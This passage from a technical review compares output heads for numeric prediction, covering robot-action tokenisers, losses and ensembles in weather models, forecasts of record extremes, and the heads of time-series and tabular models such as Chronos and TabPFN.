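Binning every number at every time step is wasteful, because successive positions in a smooth movement are nearly equal. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, describe a tokeniser called FAST that instead turns a chunk into waves of different frequencies and compresses the result into a short sequence of tokens. Other tokenisers learn their code from data. *VQ-VLA* (2025) reports that robots succeeded more often when its tokeniser was trained on more simulated movements.

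Compression makes factorization error more damaging. Every combination of ordinary bins corresponds to some movement, but many FAST sequences correspond to none. In Yi and colleagues' training runs, the head that chose tokens one at a time almost always produced valid sequences, while binned flow did so 25% to 40% of the time and binned regression never did. None of the tokenisers they tried raised binned flow above the 53.9% it reached with plain bins.

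Even if every token sequence is valid, most are unlike any in the training data. *Beyond Reconstruction* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 learned tokenisers, most with eight tokens per chunk and 128 possible values per token. That allows about $7\times10^{16}$ sequences, and the policies often produced sequences that appeared in no demonstration. Tokenisers usually learn only to reproduce demonstrated movements, so nothing in their training controls what an unfamiliar sequence will make the robot do.

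Tokenisers had to reproduce movements accurately, but accuracy didn't ensure success. Within three families of tokeniser, the less accurate ones tended to do better. Chen and colleagues therefore trained tokenisers to output the original movement even when some tokens were replaced with similar ones. They also made the tokens easier to predict. Together, these changes raised average success by about 11 points in simulation and by 36.7 points on two tasks with a real robot, although the tokenisers became slightly less accurate. The policy's output head was the same throughout, so a better tokeniser alone can raise success as much as changing the head.

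A tokeniser can also discard differences that matter. In *SA-VLA* (2026), tokenisers without information about the robot's state gave the same codes to four slightly different actions.

Some systems use both kinds of output. *X-Tokenizer* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains the backbone to predict action tokens but uses a flow head to control the robot. Replacing FAST tokens with ones that reflect the images and instructions raised the score on long tasks from 61.0 to 69.25, so the new tokens improved the features even though the robot never executed those tokens. *PointACT* (Chen, Pacaud and Schmid, 2026) uses squared error for short movements and bins for distant target positions, where there are more likely to be several possible answers.

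### Other comparisons and unfamiliar scenes

Most other comparisons use familiar scenes. *PointACT* notes that test episodes in the LIBERO benchmark differ from the training data only by small changes in object placement. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) compared five heads on LIBERO, using a backbone that had never been trained on robot data:

| Head | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Bins chosen one after another | 81.2 |
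| FAST tokens chosen one after another | 91.1 |
| Bins chosen all at once | 94.2 |
| Bins refined over several steps | 95.1 |
| Continuous diffusion | 94.9 |

Choosing all the bins at once lowered the score by less than a point here, compared with 25 points for unguided binned regression on RoboCasa. LIBERO's demonstrations rarely conflict, as Datres and colleagues' mode counts showed, so bins chosen independently rarely mix different plans. The result doesn't always hold, even on LIBERO. Yi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which bins chosen all at once scored 90.2% and regression with absolute error scored 95.3%.

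*Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model* (2026) found almost no difference between binned and continuous actions on CALVIN, where a robot carries out up to five instructions in a row. The robot completed an average of 3.68 instructions with binned actions and 3.70 with continuous ones, and using more bins lowered success. In *From Pixels to Tokens* (2026), the backbone learned to predict compressed codes for actions or for changes in the image. Predicting the codes as tokens gave success rates 2.2 to 2.7 points higher than regression with squared error. The paper's tests on real robots with unfamiliar distractors and layouts compared ways of using the codes, but did not compare tokens with regression.

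RoboCasa's "composite-unseen" category is meant to test new combinations of familiar tasks. Guidance raised binned regression's success rate in this category from about 12% to 39.4%. But Yi and colleagues' training data included six million video frames from a source with the same label, so these tasks were probably not new to the policies.

In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested seven general-purpose policies in unfamiliar scenes. Evaluators at seven universities set up their own scenes and tasks, without knowing which policy they were running. Over 4,284 attempts, policies with FAST or learned tokens ranked above those with flow heads, and policies with simple bins did worse than those with more expressive outputs. These results are evidence that a policy doesn't need a continuous head to work in new places. They are weaker evidence that tokens caused the higher ranking,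 because the policies also differed in pretraining, and Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that their open design makes it hard to vary one condition at a time.

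## Forecasting and tabular systems in use

Weather models, time-series forecasters and tabular predictors all predict numbers, but they use different output heads. Like the robot policies in RoboArena, they also differ in data and architecture, so we can learn more about the effect of the head by comparing two versions of one model than by comparing rival products. Weather forecasting has the best comparisons of this kind.

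### Why weather forecasts blur

A weather network takes the state of the atmosphere on a global grid and predicts the state a few hours later. Feeding the output back in extends the forecast to ten days or more. Most of these networks are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather, usually from 1979 onward. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, outputs about 86 million numbers per step and is trained to minimize squared error.

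Under squared error, a storm forecast in the wrong place counts as two errors, a missing storm and a false one. A weaker, smoother storm lowers the penalty. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, calculate how much smoothing is best. If the real weather varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with the real weather, the expected squared error is

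$$\sigma^2+1-2\sigma\rho$$

The error is lowest at $\sigma=\rho$. With a correlation of 0.6, a forecast as variable as the real weather has an error of 0.8, and one with only 60% of the real variability has an error of 0.64. Small features are harder to predict than large ones, and both get harder to predict with time, so fine detail fades first and keeps fading as the forecast extends further ahead.

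Subich and colleagues replaced this loss with one that scores strength and placement separately. In the example above it becomes

$$(\sigma-1)^2+2\max(\sigma^2,1)(1-\rho)$$

which is lowest at $\sigma=1$ for any correlation below 1. They continued training an existing GraphCast with the new loss for about 26 days of GPU time. The smallest features that kept most of their real strength shrank from about 1,250 km to 160 km, and forecasts of cyclone strength and strong surface winds improved. The architecture stayed the same, and the network still output a single forecast. This is good evidence that the loss caused the blur, and that removing it doesn't require a head that predicts a distribution. The original GraphCast had no extra training for comparison, but more training on squared error would not be expected to remove smoothing that the loss rewards.

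### Forecasting many possible outcomes

Most newer models avoid blur by producing an ensemble, a set of different forecasts for the same time. Diffusion models such as GenCast turn each draw of noise into one possible state of the atmosphere. Each forecast can be sharp even though their average is smooth.

Other models take noise as an extra input and train on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For $M$ forecasts $x_1,\dots,x_M$ and an outcome $y$, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, give it as

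$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac1M\sum_j|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_j\sum_k|x_j-x_k|$$

The left-hand term is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome, and the right-hand term lowers the score when the forecasts are spread out. Lower scores are better, and for a single forecast the score is the absolute error. In the steering example, where the answer is −1 or +1 with equal probability, two forecasts of 0 score 1. Two forecasts of +1 score 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so they also average 1. One forecast of −1 and one of +1 always score 0.5. The loss is therefore lower for an ensemble that covers both answers than for one that repeats the average.

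The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, where Lang and colleagues work, has versions of its AIFS model trained on squared error and on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The squared-error version loses small-scale detail as it forecasts further ahead. AIFS-CRPS has largely the same architecture, with an added noise input, and its ten-day wind maps are not visibly blurred.

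### Record-breaking weather

Blur matters most for extremes. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested GraphCast and two other networks that output a single forecast. Their test year, 2020, contained 162,751 heat records, counted by grid cell and time. The European Centre's physics-based model had smaller errors than the networks on heat, cold and wind records at nearly all forecast lengths. The networks underestimated record heat, and the shortfall grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature exceeded the previous record. The researchers concluded that these networks can't extrapolate reliably beyond their training data.

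But Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that an ideal forecast of the average would show the same pattern. Suppose temperature has a standard deviation of 1, and 80% of its variance is predictable. On days that turn out 2 standard deviations above normal, the ideal squared-error forecast averages 1.6, which is 0.4 too low. On days 4 standard deviations above normal, it averages 3.2, which is 0.8 too low. The physics model isn't affected in the same way, because it simulates one possible course of the weather and doesn't shrink toward the average.

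Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by also comparing the models on cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, broke the record. The physics model still did better. However, they mostly scored each kind of model against its own reference data. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020, scoring both kinds of model against the same reference. For two-day forecasts of heat and cold records, the networks had smaller errors against ERA5, but the physics model had smaller errors against the data that the European Centre uses to start its forecasts. For the strength of record winds, the physics model did better against either reference.

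Zhang later co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which traces much of the disagreement to scoring. The physics model tends to win when the score counts only extremes that occurred and so ignores false alarms. The networks generally win when the score also counts false alarms, though one such score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. Most of the differences arose because forecasts were systematically too weak or too strong, not because some models were worse at telling extreme days from ordinary ones. Similarly, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated every model's forecasts in the same way and found that the networks, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative about extremes in most settings. Training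 on squared error had weakened the extremes in the networks' output without removing the information about them.

#### Ensembles on the same records

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ensembles with ensembles for heat over land in 2022, which avoids setting an average against a single simulation. The study tested GenCast, a diffusion model, and FGN, a Google model trained on the CRPS and also known as WeatherNext 2. It also applied a Gaussian correction to the physics ensemble, which turns the ensemble's mean and variance into a bell curve. In the table, the probability score is the squared error of the probability of a record, as forecast three days ahead.

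| Forecast | Records above every member of the ensemble | Records observed for each one forecast | Improvement in probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Physics ensemble with Gaussian correction | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 | 21% |
| FGN | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

The physics ensemble forecast too few records. The Gaussian correction fixed most of the outright misses but forecast records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred. Wessel and colleagues suggest that a bell curve's upper tail is too heavy for temperature records. Both versions start from the same physics forecasts, so this is a fairly direct example of an assumed shape distorting the probability of rare values, although a bell curve that had the right shape but was too wide would have a similar effect.

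The ensembles ranked the same against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but all of them scored worse. Between 50% and 52% of station records lay above every member of the two learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles further beyond the old records, using a CRPS that counts only the part of the distribution beyond a threshold. For heat two days ahead, the ensembles beat the physics ensemble by 18% to 34% at the old record and by 55% to 62% at two local standard deviations beyond it. The larger gain is weak evidence of extrapolation, because only 28 readings went that far. Most of the gain came from the many cases where no such extreme occurred, because the physics ensemble forecast such extremes about eight times too often. On the 28 readings, FGN's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics ensemble's.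 The results for cold are more convincing, since all four ensembles beat the physics ensemble on the deepest records that occurred. For wind, a small version of GenCast was 29% worse than the physics ensemble even at the old record.

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the output head, because the ensembles also differ from the earlier networks in architecture and training data. A local record may also still be within the range of a global model's training data. For example, a temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Seville, and the training data include both places.

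### Storms stronger than any in training

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested how missing training data affects FourCastNet, another network that outputs a single forecast. They trained 25 copies, five on each of five datasets. The first dataset was complete. The second lacked every moment at which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. The third kept the strong cyclones but lacked the same number of moments, chosen at random. The fourth lacked strong cyclones only in the North Atlantic, and the fifth only in the western Pacific.

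They tested the copies on 20 Category 5 cyclones, whose central pressure falls below about 970 hPa. The copies trained on strong cyclones followed the intensification fairly well, though they underestimated it. Those trained without strong cyclones barely forecast a pressure below 980 hPa. When the forecast started from a cyclone already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. These copies were as accurate as the others on ordinary weather, so the usual average scores did not reveal the problem.

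All the copies had the same head and loss, so neither can explain the difference. A limit on the output values can't explain it either, because the training data still included storms outside the tropics, which often have pressures below 988. The network lacked examples of such pressures in tropical cyclones, where pressure and wind are related differently. Examples from another ocean did help, since copies trained without strong cyclones from one basin still forecast pressures well below 970 for many of the storms there.

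Repeating this experiment with a model trained with diffusion or the CRPS would show whether the head makes any difference when the data are missing. In the closest experiment so far, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026, *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*) trained StormGen, a diffusion model of rainfall over southeast Texas, without the 96 storm windows that had the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity. They then gave the model the first hours of each of these storms. For a typical storm, 34% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak. From a single hour of Hurricane Harvey's rain, the model generated storms lasting 32 to 96 hours, while the available record of Harvey covers 71 hours.

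So a diffusion head can generate storms beyond the limits of its training data. But the researchers had instructed the model to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecaster needs to find out whether a storm will become extreme. Tsao and colleagues present StormGen as a way to generate scenarios for testing flood defences.

Weak winds in current ensembles may also come from ERA5, which understates cyclone winds. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. For 41 storms in 2025, FGN gave the true position a higher probability density than the physics ensemble did in about 90% of cases, and GenCast did so in 78%. For the first several days, however, both forecast peak winds that were too low. Their wind strengths stayed close to ERA5's, even though the last stage of their training used data with stronger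 winds. If ERA5 is the cause, a different head trained on the same values would have the same error.

FGN's loss scores each place and each variable separately, but Chalumeau and colleagues found that wind and pressure in its forecasts varied together much as they do in the reference data, after correcting for errors in each variable alone. The values in one forecast can fit together because the same random perturbation affects all of them. The softmaxes that produce "Danke Dank" choose their words independently, which can lead to factorization error. In a weather forecast, such an error might be a deep low without strong winds.

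### Heads for time series

A time-series foundation model learns from a large collection of series, such as sales, traffic and electricity use, and then forecasts new ones without further training. Three well-known families each began with a different head. Amazon's Chronos had a binned head, Google's TimesFM had a point head trained on squared error, and Salesforce's Moirai had a mixture head. Moirai's mixture combines several kinds of distribution, including one suited to counts and one that allows only positive values.

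#### When a series leaves its bins

Chronos first divides a series by the average absolute value of its recent history, then assigns the scaled values to bins that range from −15 to 15. Suppose a shop sells 20 units of a spare part on one day in 40 and none on the others. The average is 0.5, so the highest bin corresponds to 7.5 units. A sale of 20 has to go into that bin, so the model can never forecast one. A series that grows fast enough also exceeds the range.

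The scaling can also make the bins too coarse. If a sensor's readings stay between 999 and 1,001, the average is about 1,000 and each bin is about 7 units wide, so all the variation fits inside one bin. Point, mixture and quantile heads have neither limit, but nothing stops their forecasts from drifting to absurd values.

Gillman and colleagues replaced the last layer of a Chronos model with their smoother Fourier head, and forecasts improved by 3.5% across 20 benchmarks that the model had not seen in training. The bins covered no wider a range, so the gain came from a better distribution within it. The researchers also suggest placing more of the bins where most values lie, which would represent common values more precisely and rare ones less precisely.

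#### The move to quantiles

Later versions of all three families, including Chronos-Bolt, Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM 2.5, can output quantiles, values that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. For a probability $\tau$ and a predicted quantile $q$, the loss is

$$\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\(1-\tau)(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

At $\tau=0.9$, a prediction that is 10 too low has a loss of 9, and one that is 10 too high has a loss of 1. The average loss is lowest when 90% of outcomes fall below the prediction. Averaging this loss over all values of $\tau$ and doubling it gives the CRPS, so the forecasting families now use a loss close to the one some weather models use.

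Speed is one clear reason the newer versions of Chronos use a quantile head. The original generates one value at a time and must repeat the whole forecast many times to produce a range of outcomes. A quantile head can output the ranges for many future steps at once, with no fixed bins. The newer versions also changed in architecture and training data, so their better scores don't show how much the head contributed.

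Quantiles for separate days don't show how the days are related. Suppose demand on each of seven days is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The 0.9 quantile for each day is about 126. If the days are independent, the 0.9 quantile for the week's total is 768, but if they all rise and fall together, it is 879. A head that outputs only daily quantiles gives the same forecast in both cases. Sampling one day after another, as the original Chronos does, can capture the difference.

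A quantile head also gives no estimates beyond its outermost levels. Chronos-Bolt's levels run from 0.1 to 0.9, so its forecast doesn't indicate how bad the worst tenth of outcomes could be.

### TabPFN's intervals

TabPFN predicts one column of a table from the others. Its makers, the company Prior Labs, pretrained it on synthetic tables, so it needs no further training on a user's own table. It has a binned head with intervals of unequal width. If interval $k$ runs from $b_k$ to $b_{k+1}$ and gets probability $p_k$, the density inside it is

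$$\frac{p_k}{b_{k+1}-b_k}$$

Prior Labs fixed the interval borders before pretraining, making the intervals narrow where synthetic answers were common and wide in the tails. For each new table, the program shifts and rescales the borders to match the mean and standard deviation of the known answers.

The forecast is therefore coarsest for extreme values. If house prices have a standard deviation of 50,000 dollars and an interval in the tail is two standard deviations wide, the head treats all prices within that 100,000-dollar interval as equally likely. Because of the stretching, one outlier can also affect every prediction. Adding a castle worth 5 million dollars to 99 houses averaging 300,000 raises the standard deviation from 50,000 to about 470,000. Without further adjustment, every interval becomes about nine times as wide, including those that cover ordinary houses.

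By default, TabPFN returns the mean of its predicted distribution. Prior Labs warn that the mean can fall between two modes, at an unlikely value, as 325,000 dollars is for the listing that omits the flooding. Users can avoid this error by looking at the full distribution, which takes no extra computation. Prior Labs also advise caution with inputs well outside the training range, because the model doesn't flag them.

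### Extrapolating a sine wave

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares TabPFN, TimesFM and an ordinary network with five hidden layers and a point head. Each model received one full cycle of a sine wave, from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, and had to predict the next cycle. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the wave's average size, so a model that always predicted 0 would score 100%.

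| Model | Error with plain inputs | Error with $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |

With plain inputs, TabPFN and the ordinary network fitted the first cycle to within 0.3% but did worse on the second than a constant prediction of 0 would have. The extra inputs repeat with every cycle, so the second cycle is the same to the model as the first. They also include the answer, which is much more help than inputs usually give. TabPFN's weights and head stayed the same, so the change in inputs alone accounts for the drop in its second-cycle error from 226.2% to 0.1%.

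The head doesn't explain the differences with plain inputs either, because TimesFM and the ordinary network both give point forecasts. TimesFM seems to have learned in pretraining that waves usually repeat. Aguilar and colleagues tested this with a polynomial that stays within about 1% of the sine wave over the first cycle and then diverges sharply. TimesFM continued the polynomial as a wave too, with an error of 99.8%. The two curves are almost indistinguishable over the first cycle, so any model that continues one of them correctly does so because of an assumption it already had.

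In another test, the models learned $x^2$ from noisy examples between 1 and 2 and had to continue it to 10. This time the researchers supplied the logarithms of both $x$ and the answer, which turn the curve into a straight line. A straight-line fit had an error of 3.2%. TabPFN's predictions stayed within the range of the answers it had seen, and its error was 85.4%. The ordinary network's point head can predict values outside that range, but its error was still 83.3%.
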